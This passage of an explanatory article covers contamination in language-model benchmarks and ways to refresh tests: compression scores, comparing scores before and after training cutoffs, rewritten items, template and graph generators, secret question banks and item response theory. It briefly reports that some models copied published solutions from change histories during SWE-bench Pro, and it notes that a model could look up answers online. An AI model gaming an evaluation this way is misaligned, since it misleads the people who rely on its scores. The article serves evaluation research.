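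Uncheatable Eval uses new text as its own answer key. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, designed it for base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. A base model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). An ideal code based on those probabilities needs −log₂(probability) bits for the token that actually comes next, which is 1 bit at a probability of 1/2 and 3 bits at 1/8. A model that predicts a text well can therefore compress it into fewer bits. The score is

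compression rate = 100 × (bits needed by the model) / (8 × bytes in the original text).

Suppose a 12-byte text consists of three tokens, and the model assigns them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Encoding the text then takes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 bits instead of 96, a compression rate of 6.25%.

Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples collected in July 2026, including news, fiction, scientific papers and code. Gemma-4-31B had an average rate of 6.00%, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B had 8.62% (lower is better). The models' ranking depends partly on the mix of texts. Gemma-4-31B did much better than Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on non-English encyclopedia articles (6.09% against 7.49%) but slightly worse on mathematics papers (5.98% against 5.78%).

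Across 80 models, better compression of technical text was associated with higher accuracy on MMLU (rank correlation −0.88). But larger models do better on both measures, and these models ranged from under one billion to more than 30 billion parameters, so the correlation doesn't show that a small difference in compression identifies the better of two models of similar size.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

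Dated items also offer a way to look for contamination, by comparing a model's scores on items from before and after its cutoff. As before, a leak inflates the score on the older items by c(1 − p), where c is the leaked share and p is the share that the model would solve without help. The expected fall is therefore

fall = c(1 − p) + h,

where h is the number of points by which the newer items are harder. With c = 0.20 and p = 0.50, the leak adds 10 points to the older score. Newer items that are 10 points harder would produce the same fall without any leak, and newer items that are 10 points easier would hide the leak completely.

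Jain and colleagues found "stark" falls in three models' scores on LeetCode problems. DeepSeek's scores fell after August 2023, GPT-4o's after October 2023 and Codestral's after January 2024. The different dates are the strongest part of this evidence because, if the contests had simply become harder in September 2023, GPT-4o's scores should have fallen then too. Instead, they fell at about the time of its own training cutoff.

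The size of each fall is much less certain. LiveCodeBench had about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so at a score of 50% a single month's result has a standard error of 12 points. Pooling all the months on each side of GPT-4o's cutoff still leaves a standard error of more than 6 points for the difference between the two periods. Pairing items cannot reduce this error, because the two periods have none in common.

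A model that could not have seen either set of items provides a check on difficulty. SWE-rebench makes this possible, because Badertdinov and colleagues ran the same models on tasks from January 2025 and from March and April 2025:

| Model | January tasks solved | March–April tasks solved | Change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.1% | 26.7% | −4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 version | 19.1% | 21.9% | +2.8 |
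| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.2% | 11.2% | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.2% | 9.3% | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.7% | 3.2% | +0.5 |

The last four models came out before January 2025, so leakage cannot explain their results, and all did slightly better on the newer tasks. GPT-4.1, released on 14 April 2025, did worse on them. A leak would produce such a drop, but this one is also well within the range of chance. The published percentages are consistent with 117 tasks in January and 105 in March and April, which gives a standard error of up to 6 points for GPT-4.1's change. The paper's much smaller errors, 0.8 and 1.1 points, cover only variation between repeated runs on the same tasks. The score of a DeepSeek model released in late March 2025 hardly changed, from 21.7% to 21.3%.

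Badertdinov and colleagues also compared the March–April tasks with SWE-bench Verified, where that later DeepSeek model had scored 39.7%. They suggest that contamination may have inflated some of the older scores. But the new tasks come from different projects and had no human review, so the 18-point drop could have several causes. Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. The March version of DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 points higher than the December version on SWE-bench Verified but 0.6 points lower on the new tasks. The gain on the old benchmark may not have carried over, though the 105 new tasks are too few to be sure.

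The largest of these comparisons uses crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. In *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) built Live-kBench from bugs that an automated testing service reports to kernel developers. They split 534 bugs by whether developers fixed them before or after the end of January 2025, the published cutoff of both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

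They measured how often a model's patch stopped the crash, and how often another language model judged that the patch also had the same structure and logic as the developers' fix. Matching the developers' fix is the more direct sign of memory, because many different patches can stop a crash. Over ten attempts per bug, Gemini 3 Pro produced a matching patch for 33.0% of the older bugs and 26.3% of the newer ones. The difference is 6.8 points, with a standard error of 4.0, so it could be due to chance. The paper's headline figure of 25% is the same difference in relative terms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the developers' fix in 13.3% of attempts on older bugs and 11.3% on newer ones.

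The agreement between the two models adds little evidence of leakage, because they have the same training cutoff and were tested on the same bugs. If the newer bugs were harder, both models would do worse on them even without leakage. Testing a model with a later cutoff on the same bugs would help to show whether leakage or difficulty explains the drop.

Evaluators can also match older and newer items by difficulty. Suppose a model solves 80% of easy items and 30% of hard ones in both periods. If 60% of the older items are easy but only 40% of the newer ones are, its score falls from 60% to 50% even if no items leaked. If the evaluator instead picks subsets with equal numbers of easy and hard items, the model scores 55% in both periods, and the false sign of contamination disappears.

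Huang and colleagues compared their two sets of bugs and found no notable difference. Small fixes of one to five lines made up 42% of the older set and 47% of the newer one. Most parts of the kernel in the older set also appeared in the newer one, but 15% of the newer bugs came from parts missing from the older set. A matched comparison would leave those bugs out, but it would still not account for unrecorded differences, since two bugs in the same part of the kernel with fixes of the same length can differ a lot in difficulty.

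### Rewriting can remove the fall

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, examined how much the drop in scores after a model's training cutoff depends on the wording of the problems. They used a language model, o4-mini, to rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same programs still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a drop after their cutoffs on the original problems, but neither showed a clear drop on the rewritten ones.

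This is less damaging to LiveCodeBench than it may seem. If the later problems had been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting, because the solutions were the same. Instead the fall disappeared, which suggests that the models had recognised the older problems by their wording. o4-mini may also have made the later problems easier to understand. Lost recall would lower scores on older problems, while clearer wording would raise scores on newer ones. The paper plots these scores but does not discuss which changed.

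In a larger experiment in the same paper, eight models answered 1,643 questions that o4-mini had written from theorems in mathematics and physics papers. They scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers released after their cutoffs, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 3.8. When the researchers instead removed words from abstracts and asked models to fill them in, scores usually fell after the cutoff, by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three older models and by 0.7 to 2.3 points for three newer ones. Some of this drop may be due to new terms and topics in later papers, which would make the missing words harder to guess even without a leak.

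Rewriting questions doesn't always remove the fall in scores after a model's cutoff. On questions about dated events from Wikipedia, GPT-4o mini scored 7.6 points lower for events after its cutoff than for earlier ones with the original wording, and 5.0 points lower with the new wording. A model without web access cannot know about later events, so we should expect some fall however the questions are worded.

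These results call for one more term in the formula. Let s be the share of the leaked items that the model can still recall when it sees them in the test's wording. Then

fall = s × c(1 − p) + h.

With c = 0.20, p = 0.50 and equally hard items, the score falls by 10 points if s = 1 but only 1 point if s = 0.1. None of the tests above could detect a 1-point fall. Similar scores on older and newer items therefore don't show that a model has never seen the older ones, and *Test of Time* makes the same point. They do suggest that leakage isn't raising the score much, provided the newer items aren't easier. Because the comparison measures how much a leak helps, it is enough for judging whether a score is fair but not for finding out what was in the training data.

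Rewording test items does not guarantee a small s, as the earlier experiments with training on rephrased items showed. Seeing one copy of a problem among billions of web pages probably affects a model less than deliberate training on it does.

*Test of Time* offers some direct evidence of this from 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model. The researchers estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced each of the model's answers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in questions but only 17.5% of the questions that a language model wrote.

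A better test for contamination would use both wordings in both periods. Suppose the score falls between periods by 12 points with the original wording and by 3 points with the new wording. If rewriting didn't change the difficulty of the items, h is the same in both comparisons and cancels out, so the 9-point difference is due to recall of the original wording. The leak's full effect may be larger, because the model may also recall some of the rewritten items.

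### Uncertain dates, copied material and web access

All these comparisons depend on dates reported by developers, which may be incomplete. Using the release date is safer, and SWE-rebench marks any result that includes issues older than the model's release. But this leaves few items for a new model. SWE-rebench's first data ended in April 2025, so GPT-4.1 had only about two weeks of tasks that were certain to be new.

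An item can also have more than one date. Live-kBench uses the date of the fix, so a bug reported in December 2024 and fixed in February 2025 counts as new, even though the crash report and some of the discussion may be in the training data. Yang and colleagues draw questions from new biology papers and date each paper by when it entered PubMed, which is closer than the official publication date to when the paper became public. An earlier draft posted elsewhere could still be in the training data.

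New material may also repeat old material. A contest problem can be a known problem with a new story, and a new source file can contain code that programmers have copied for years. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen copies of their test texts. Filtering by date does not remove such items, so evaluators also need to search for similar older ones.

New items also do little to stop developers from tuning models to a familiar type of task. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) released 32,079 training tasks in 20 programming languages, collected in much the same way as the benchmark's own, so developers can train models on tasks similar to those SWE-rebench will use next month.

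A model with web access can also look up a published solution during the test, much as some models copied solutions from the change histories in SWE-bench Pro. Yang and colleagues recommend limiting search results to material from before the model's release. Evaluators can also turn off the browsing tool, but a model that can run commands on an internet-connected computer could still find the solution. In forecasting tests, reading current news is a legitimate part of the task until the outcome is known. However, a model could copy the odds from a betting market, and its score would then partly reflect the bettors' judgement.

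## How can new test items be generated or drawn from a private bank?

Contests, software projects and news sites supply a limited number of new items each month. A program can produce thousands in an afternoon by filling in templates, building problems from random parts or rewriting old items, and a language model can write new ones from a textbook. Organisers can also collect a large store of questions, keep it secret and show each model a small part of it. All these methods avoid exact copies of published items. It is harder to be sure that the new answers are right and the new items are as hard as the old ones.

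### Templates with changing names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known template test, turned 100 of the school word problems in GSM8k into templates. For each problem, an annotator marks the names and numbers as variables, sets the values each may take, and adds conditions that keep the problem sensible. A program then picks random values that meet the conditions and calculates the answer.

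An invented template might read: "[Name] shares [t] [things] equally among [f] friends. Each friend then buys [b] more. How many does each friend have?" The answer is t/f + b. The number t must be a multiple of f, or the program could share 13 stickers among 3 friends. Three items from this template are:

| Name | Things | t | f | b | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mia | stickers | 12 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
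| Omar | marbles | 20 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Priya | stamps | 1,176 | 14 | 38 | 122 |

All three items need one division and one addition, but Priya's needs long division. A model that chooses the right steps can still get that division wrong. The main weakness of templates is that changing the numbers can change the difficulty, even when the steps stay the same.

Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that each template reproduced the original answer from the original numbers, and reviewed ten random items per template by hand. They then made 50 versions of each problem, which gave 50 tests of 100 items. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original problems was towards the top of the range of scores on the new tests. Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 fell from 42.0% to an average of 30.5%, and Gemma2-9b-it from 87.0% to 79.1%. GPT-4o barely changed (95.0% to 94.9%), and o1-mini rose from 93.0% to 94.5%. The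 best score on the original problems was o1-preview's, but GPT-4o and o1-mini scored higher than it did on the new ones. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers.

### Weak reasoning, sampling noise or harder arithmetic?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. They argue that a pupil who understands a problem should not fail it because a name or number has changed.

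Their better evidence comes from a version of the test with irrelevant details added. In one item, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Details like this reduced GPT-4o's average from 94.9% to 63.1% and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%. Harder arithmetic can't explain falls of that size. Some items are debatable, though. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a careful reader might well think the donated ones matter.

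The drops in score from changing names and numbers are much less certain. Phi-3-mini scored 85.0% on the 100 original problems and averaged 80.7% on 50 new versions of the test, whose scores had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the original problems were an ordinary draw from the templates, their score would often be 3 points away from the average, and the drop of 4.3 points is only 1.5 standard deviations. The drop is large compared with the standard error of the 50-test average, which is 0.4 points, but that standard error doesn't include the variation in the original score.

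*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), by Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, objects that Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test that treats the original score as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues now accept that the falls in score are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, but reply that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. The agreement between 21 models doesn't settle the matter, because all of them answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have slightly easy numbers, most models would show a fall.

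Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models, using a statistical method that gives each template its own difficulty. Only 8 models' scores changed significantly. The other 12 may have got slightly worse, because 100 templates are too few to reliably detect a fall of 3 or 4 points.

Długosz and colleagues also found that the whole numbers in the new items tend to be larger than those in the other set. To see whether this affected the scores, they measured each item's number size as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. This would be 1.9 for Mia's stickers and 5.8 for Priya's stamps. After they adjusted for number size, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

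The remaining causes seem to differ between models. Phi-2's score no longer fell when it wrote a short program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. Gemma-2b's no longer fell when the prompt had it list the given quantities first, so it had perhaps been mixing up what each number referred to. For Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the researchers could suggest only that the models were repeating patterns from their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the problem, because Gemma2-9B adds four-digit numbers almost perfectly. That seems right for Gemma2-9B, but arithmetic does seem to have been the problem for Phi-2.

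GSM-Symbolic shows that several small models of 2024 did worse when the numbers changed, for a mix of reasons. It is weak evidence about language models in general, and weaker still about current ones. On the basic version, the accuracy of the strongest 2024 models had already dropped little. All the models that Długosz and colleagues tested have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a LessWrong post about the frontier models of 2026, notes that people still often cite the original claims and that its author had seen no follow-up showing that they no longer hold.

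### Items built from a graph of operations

A template needs an existing problem, while a graph-based test builds its problems from nothing. Chen and colleagues describe DyVal, which uses directed acyclic graphs: points, or nodes, joined by one-way arrows that never form a loop. In an arithmetic version, the procedure is as follows:

1. A program chooses how many nodes and arrows the graph will have.
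2. It puts random numbers in the starting nodes and random operations in the others.
3. It works out the value of every node in order.
4. It turns each node into a sentence by a fixed rule.
5. The model has to give the value of the final node.

A small item of this kind might read: "E is D times C. C is 3. D is the sum of A and B. A is 4. B is 7. What is E?" The answer is 33. Adding a node F, equal to E minus A, and asking for F instead makes the problem one step longer and changes the answer to 29. The program computes the answer while it builds the graph, so the answer key should be right unless the program has a bug.

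The size of the graph sets the difficulty. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it solves 90% of five-step problems but only 67% of twenty-step ones. Long problems can therefore distinguish between models that all look nearly perfect on short ones.

Mirzadeh and colleagues saw this when they added or removed rules in their templates. One of their items asks for the price of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute. The table gives the answer to this item as the rules accumulate, and three models' average scores on all the items at each level:

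| Rule added | Answer | Gemma2-9b-it | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $36 | 84.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| $0.50 a minute after 10 minutes | $31 | 79.1% | 94.9% | 92.7% |
| $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes | $24 | 68.1% | 93.9% | 95.4% |
| 25% off bills over $10 | $18 | 41.8% | 88.0% | 94.0% |

The gap between Gemma2-9b-it and o1-preview grows from 9 points to 52.

Graph-based items are too alike. Few real tasks resemble tracing sums through a list of short sentences, so a high score is weak evidence of broader ability. Some tests use richer material. For example, NPHardEval sets route-planning puzzles on random maps, and S3Eval has models run random queries on random database tables. Even so, Chen and colleagues warn that fixed rules limit variety.

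### Rewriting an item without changing its answer

Programs are easy to rewrite safely because a computer can check that the old and new versions do the same thing. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* (NeurIPS 2025) uses a technique called mutation to rewrite the programs in tests of how well models understand code. Mutation changes a program's text but preserves its behaviour.

Suppose a program adds the even numbers from 1 to n, and the model must say what it returns for n = 5. The answer is 2 + 4 = 6. A mutation might rename the variable "total" to "x7", replace one kind of loop with another, and negate a condition while swapping its two branches. The program still returns 6, but a model that has memorised the original text may not recognise the new version.

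All ten models in the study did significantly worse on the mutated programs, and the relative ranking of some pairs of models changed sharply. Leakage could cause both effects, but so could the loss of useful clues. Renaming a variable from "total" to "x7", for example, removes a clue to its purpose. The main weakness of rewriting is that two programs can behave identically without being equally easy to understand. Evaluators could distinguish the two causes with the comparison from the previous section, using original and mutated versions of both old and newly written programs.

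Ordinary text has no such automatic check. A language model that rewords a question may change its meaning or make it clearer, as may have happened in the *Test of Time* experiment. Chen and colleagues report that human reviewers checked LatestEval, a reading test that language models write from recent articles, and found that about 10% of its items misrepresented the article or had no proper answer.

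### Questions made from textbooks

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Encyclo-K*, store statements instead of questions. Workers took screenshots of passages in 62 university textbooks, and a language model turned them into 21,525 self-contained statements. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote false counterparts, which brought the total to 43,019. For each question, a program draws 8 to 10 statements at random and builds 4 to 8 options, each listing a few of them. The model being tested must pick the option whose statements are correct.

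A shortened, invented example has four statements: (i) sound travels faster in water than in air; (ii) light travels faster in glass than in a vacuum; (iii) ice is less dense than liquid water; (iv) water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain than at sea level. The options are "i and ii", "i and iii" and "iii and iv". The answer is "i and iii".

On 5,038 such questions, GPT-5.1 scored 62.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 61.8% and the weakest of more than 50 models 9.7%. Liang and colleagues also drew five separate question sets for three models. Each model's score varied by two or three points, and their ranking didn't change. But these models were about ten points apart, so the result is no evidence that the method can rank GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, which differ by 0.3 points. Changing the number of answer options gives some control over difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.1% with four options and 44.9%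 with ten, partly because the chance of guessing correctly falls from 25% to 10%.

The main weakness is that some statements labelled false may be true, because the workers checked only that statements were complete and well formed. If 1% of statements have the wrong label, 8.6% of nine-statement questions (1 − 0.99⁹) contain at least one such statement. Leaks also remain a risk, because a model that had learned the 43,019 labels could answer any combination of statements, even though there are too many combinations to memorise.

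In FLAME, language models write whole questions. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, describe a procedure that starts from the solution:

1. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, summarises a textbook chapter and maps which concepts depend on which.
2. It builds a solution as a graph of steps, each of which applies something from the chapter.
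3. It writes a multiple-choice question that those steps solve.
4. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks the steps, the answer and the wrong options, and returns faulty questions for repair.
5. A program removes near-duplicates.

A simple finance question might ask for a project's net present value. The steps would be to discount next year's income of $110 at 10%, which gives $100, and then subtract a cost of $90, which leaves $10. Someone who forgot to discount would choose $20. Checking a finished chain of steps is easier than solving the question, so the verifying model should catch more errors.

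Islam and colleagues used this approach to make 1,854 items on machine learning and finance for $515, or about 28 cents each. Checking is the slow part, because their two experts needed 24 minutes per item. The experts found 3 wrong answers in a random sample of 100 machine-learning items and none in 102 finance items. Islam and colleagues compare this with published error rates of 5% for GSM8k and 6.5% for MMLU. However, 3 errors in 100 are consistent with a true error rate for the machine-learning items from under 1% to about 8.5%.

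The best of 12 models solved 72% of the machine-learning items, 68% of the corporate-finance items and 50% of the personal-finance items. The models that wrote and verified the items were also tested, so items that Gemini wrote and Claude approved may suit those two models better than GPT-5.4.

Islam and colleagues also looked for signs of memorisation in these three models. They hid one wrong option of a question and had the model guess its exact wording, which is hard to do without having seen the item. The models succeeded much less often on FLAME than on older benchmarks. This suggests that the older benchmarks had leaked, but any unpublished benchmark ought to pass this check. Repeating it a year after FLAME's release would be more informative.

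### What makes a good generator?

Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for judging refreshed tests:

| Criterion | What to measure | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | Share of answers that a reliable authority confirms | Experts confirmed 97 of 100 machine-learning answers in FLAME |
| Scalability | New items per original item and unit of cost | A person has to write each GSM-Symbolic template |
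| Collision | Share of items that two editions have in common | Two random draws of 1,000 from 220,000 share four or five items on average |
| Stable complexity | How much difficulty varies between editions | Larger numbers make a template harder |
| Diversity | How much new items differ from the originals and from each other | Items from one template share all their steps |
| Interpretability | Whether a person can follow how each item came about | Easy with fixed rules, hard when a model writes the item |

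They give GSM-Symbolic no credit for scalability, and they give the tests written entirely by models no credit for interpretability. LiveCodeBench, which uses whatever problems the contest sites publish, gets no credit for stable complexity.

The measure of complexity is the variance in difficulty between new editions, so a generator that made every edition harder than the original test by the same amount would get a perfect score. GSM-Symbolic may have come close to this, with larger numbers across its new items. An evaluator who wants to compare new scores with old ones also has to measure how much the difficulty has shifted from the original.

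A low collision rate can also be misleading, because a developer can train a model on a generator's output. Suppose a public generator has 100 templates, and a developer trains a model on thousands of items from 60 of them. The test items may never appear in the training data, but if the model now solves every item from those 60 templates and 60% of the rest, it scores 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84%. This is the earlier formula for leaked items, with c as the share of templates the model has practised.

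Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 items from 50 templates with one added rule, then tested it on other templates. Its score rose slightly on items with one added rule and fell on items with two, so the training seems to have taught it little about problems in general. The experiment doesn't show how much the model would have gained on the templates it had practised, which is the figure that matters for a public generator. Organisers can estimate that gain by keeping some templates secret and comparing scores on the secret and public ones, provided the two groups are equally hard.

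### Drawing from a secret bank

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) keep the whole question bank secret in *LLMEval-Fair*. They collected 78,009 questions from exams at Chinese universities, had two reviewers check each one, and used a language model to expand the set to 220,000. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options becomes four fill-in-the-blank questions. For each test, a program draws 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten disciplines, matching the bank's mix of question types and subfields. It removes the answers before sending the questions and makes the model being tested answer in a fixed order. GPT-4o then grades each answer from 0 to 3.

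ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro came first with 93.7%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (91.2%), GPT-5 (87.9%) and GPT-4o (82.5%). Zhang and colleagues report that this ranking differs from those on fixed tests and that models level off at around 90%, which they suggest reflects a limit of current designs. Faulty questions or grading errors could produce the same ceiling, especially as the grader is one of the weaker models in the table.

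When models get different questions, some may get easier ones. The proposed remedy is a relative score, which is the model's score divided by the best model's. GPT-5's relative score is 87.90/93.67, or 93.8%. But every published relative score has the same divisor, 93.67, so the division cannot change the ranking or correct for differences in question difficulty.

Doubao's score had a puzzling variance of 0.00 over three independent draws of 1,000 questions. A model's score should vary by roughly half a point between draws of that size because the questions differ, even if its ability never changes. Outsiders would need the three lists of questions and the grades to find out why Doubao's did not.

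A single-use test keeps its questions secret only until everyone has taken it. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, by Liang, Yu and colleagues, presents ArxivRoll, which makes a new test every six months from recent papers on the preprint server arXiv. A program turns a passage into one of three kinds of item. The model must put shuffled sentences in order, fill gaps with the right sentences, or choose the sentence that comes next. In an ordering item that reads "A. It then rests for an hour. B. Mix the flour and water into a dough. C. Finally, bake it", for example, the right order is B, A, C. After the evaluation, the organisers publish the items and mark them as expired.

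Llama3-8B's scores on 32 versions of the test, all drawn from the same papers, had a standard deviation of less than one point. The test's model rankings correlated with Chatbot Arena's at 0.61 to 0.76, depending on the kind of item. The scores of individual models are harder to trust. Phi-4-Reasoning ordered only 2% of the computer-science passages correctly, although guessing among four orders would give 25%. Qwen3-14B scored 4.7%, while the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%. Answers were limited to 50 tokens, which probably cut off models that reason at length before they answered.

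This also affects ArxivRoll's measure of how much public benchmarks flatter a model. For a public and a private test in the same field, it is

2 × (public score − private score) / (public score + private score).

A model with 80% on the public test and 40% on the private one gets 0.67. A harder private test would produce the same number, as would a model running out of space. Qwen2.5-72B has the highest value in the study, 1.41, but that is weak evidence of cheating.

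### Secrecy against outside checking

Keeping test items private makes leaks less likely but errors harder to find. Outside engineers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its items were public. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, accept that private testing prevents leaks but object that it makes independent verification harder.

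A private bank doesn't stay entirely private, because questions for most leading models have to go through the developer's servers. Evaluators can run a model on their own computers if its weights are published. Removing the answers stops the developer from copying the key, but the developer could still keep the questions and have experts or a stronger model answer them.

Suppose a developer has had ten models tested on LLMEval-Fair, each on three draws of 1,000 questions. Its servers would then have received up to 30,000 questions, or 14% of the bank. If its next model had learned the answers to all of these and would otherwise score 85%, a new random draw would overstate its ability by 0.14 × 0.15, or about 2 points, which is enough to change the model's place in the upper part of the ranking.

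LLMEval-Fair has a rule against reusing questions, but its value depends on its scope. If the rule applies to each model separately, a developer's next model may get questions that the company has already received. If it applies across all models, 220 draws use up the bank, and nearly 60 models with at least three draws each have already taken about 180. A new question may also be a variant of an old one, since the bank's 220,000 questions come from 78,009 originals. Zhang and colleagues keep adding questions, which these limits make necessary.

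Single-use tests handle this better because their items never return, so exposure matters little and anyone can check the items after publication. However, the organisers have to test all the models at about the same time, or a developer could train a later model on questions an earlier one received. As with other refreshed tests, scores from different editions are also hard to compare.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose a way to publish a test without publishing its text. When a model reads a question, it turns the words into long lists of numbers, from which it produces its answer. The organisers would release only the numbers needed for answering and the correct answers. Standard training needs the words, so developers could not easily train on the items. The scheme works only if nobody can easily recover the text from the numbers. Each model represents text with different numbers, so evaluators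 would have to translate the released ones for each new model, and a poor translation would lower that model's score. Outsiders could rerun the test but could not read the questions to check whether they were fair.

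## How does an adaptive test match questions to a model's ability?

LLMEval-Fair draws its 1,000 questions at random, so a model that scores over 90% probably spends most of the test on questions it was almost certain to get right. An adaptive test would skip most of these. It gives a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, until its estimate of the model's ability is precise enough. The French psychologist Alfred Binet tested children in roughly this way in 1905, according to *Computer-Adaptive Testing* (Linacre, 2000). Admission tests such as the GRE and GMAT have long done it by computer.

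Models that take an adaptive test answer different questions, and in a well-run test almost every model gets about half of them right, so their percentages of right answers can't be compared. Item response theory makes the results comparable by placing models and questions on one scale, so that a right answer to a hard question counts for more than one to an easy question.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

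The theory gives each language model an ability, θ (theta), and each item a difficulty, b. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the scale is a convention. Baker (2001), in *The Basics of Item Response Theory*, puts its midpoint at 0 and notes that most values fall between −3 and 3. The simplest version, known as the one-parameter or Rasch model, is

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

P(correct) is the chance of a right answer, and exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. This chance depends only on the gap between the language model's ability and the item's difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. When ability is one unit lower than difficulty, the chance is 27%. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e.

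Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any of these chances. Organisers therefore have to choose the zero point, usually the average ability of the models whose answers they used to set up the test. An ability of 1.6 describes a model's position only relative to that group.

The one-parameter formula assumes that the chance of success rises equally steeply for all items. The two-parameter version drops this assumption by adding a discrimination, a, for each item:

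P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

With a = 2, a model whose ability is one unit above the item's difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time, and a model one unit below does so 12% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so the item separates the two models much less clearly.

An item has negative discrimination when weaker models do better on it than stronger ones, which often points to a wrong answer key. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *From Static Benchmarks to Adaptive Testing*, give an example from the reading test SQuAD. The official answer to why demand for rentals decreased is that demand for higher-quality housing increased, and they class this answer as a labelling error. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, remove items with negative discrimination.

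Faulty items can greatly affect a model's score and ranking. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026) report in *A Measurement Science Roadmap* that statistical checks of this kind flagged about 8.8% of GSM8k's items. One fault was a grader that accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". On the revised test, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 80.9% to 94.6%, and its rank rose from ninth to second of 11 models. Removing 8.8% of the items could have raised its score to 88.7% at most, so the revision must also have changed the marking of some remaining answers.

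Multiple-choice items need one more number, because even a very weak model sometimes picks the right option. The three-parameter version is

P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where c is the chance that a model of very low ability gets the item right. With four equally tempting options, c is 0.25. A model whose ability equals the difficulty then succeeds 62.5% of the time, so b no longer marks the point of even chances.

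### Why a well-matched item tells the most

Suppose one model is 0.1 units more able than another. On an item matched to the weaker model, the weaker model has a 50% chance of answering correctly and the stronger one has a 52.5% chance. On an item three units easier, the chances are 95.3% and 95.7%, so the difference in ability hardly affects the results.

In the one-parameter model, the slope of the curve at any point is P(1 − P). A single answer, scored 1 or 0, also has a variance of P(1 − P). Fisher information, the usual measure of how much an answer reveals about ability, is the square of the slope divided by the variance:

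information = (P(1 − P))²/(P(1 − P)) = P(1 − P).

Answers to easy items are less noisy, but the flatter slope more than cancels this advantage. Information is greatest at P = 0.5, where it is 0.25. If the items are independent, their information adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(total information). A standard error of 0.3 therefore requires a total of 1/0.09, or 11.1:

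| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information per item | Items needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 48 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 246 |

An item that is too hard loses as much information as one that is too easy by the same amount. The loss is small when the mismatch is small. Linacre describes an exam for nursing students that deliberately begins with items half a unit too easy, to encourage the candidates, and this reduces the information by only 6%. Larger mismatches lose much more, which is why a saturated benchmark needs so many items to separate the leading models.

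The most informative items also change as a model improves. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) simulated a model whose ability rises steadily during training and calculated which items of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, would be most informative at each stage. The best items early in training were very different from the best items at the end.

With discrimination included, the information is a²P(1 − P). A matched item, whose difficulty equals the model's ability, supplies 1.0 when a = 2, so a standard error of 0.3 takes 12 such items, compared with 45 when a = 1. Highly discriminating items are useful only near their own difficulty. If the model's ability is three units away, the item with a = 2 supplies less than 0.01, while one with a = 1 supplies 0.045. Guessing reduces information at every ability level. With a guessing rate of c = 0.25 and a = 1, a matched item supplies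 0.15, and a standard error of 0.3 takes 75 of them.

### Calibrating the bank

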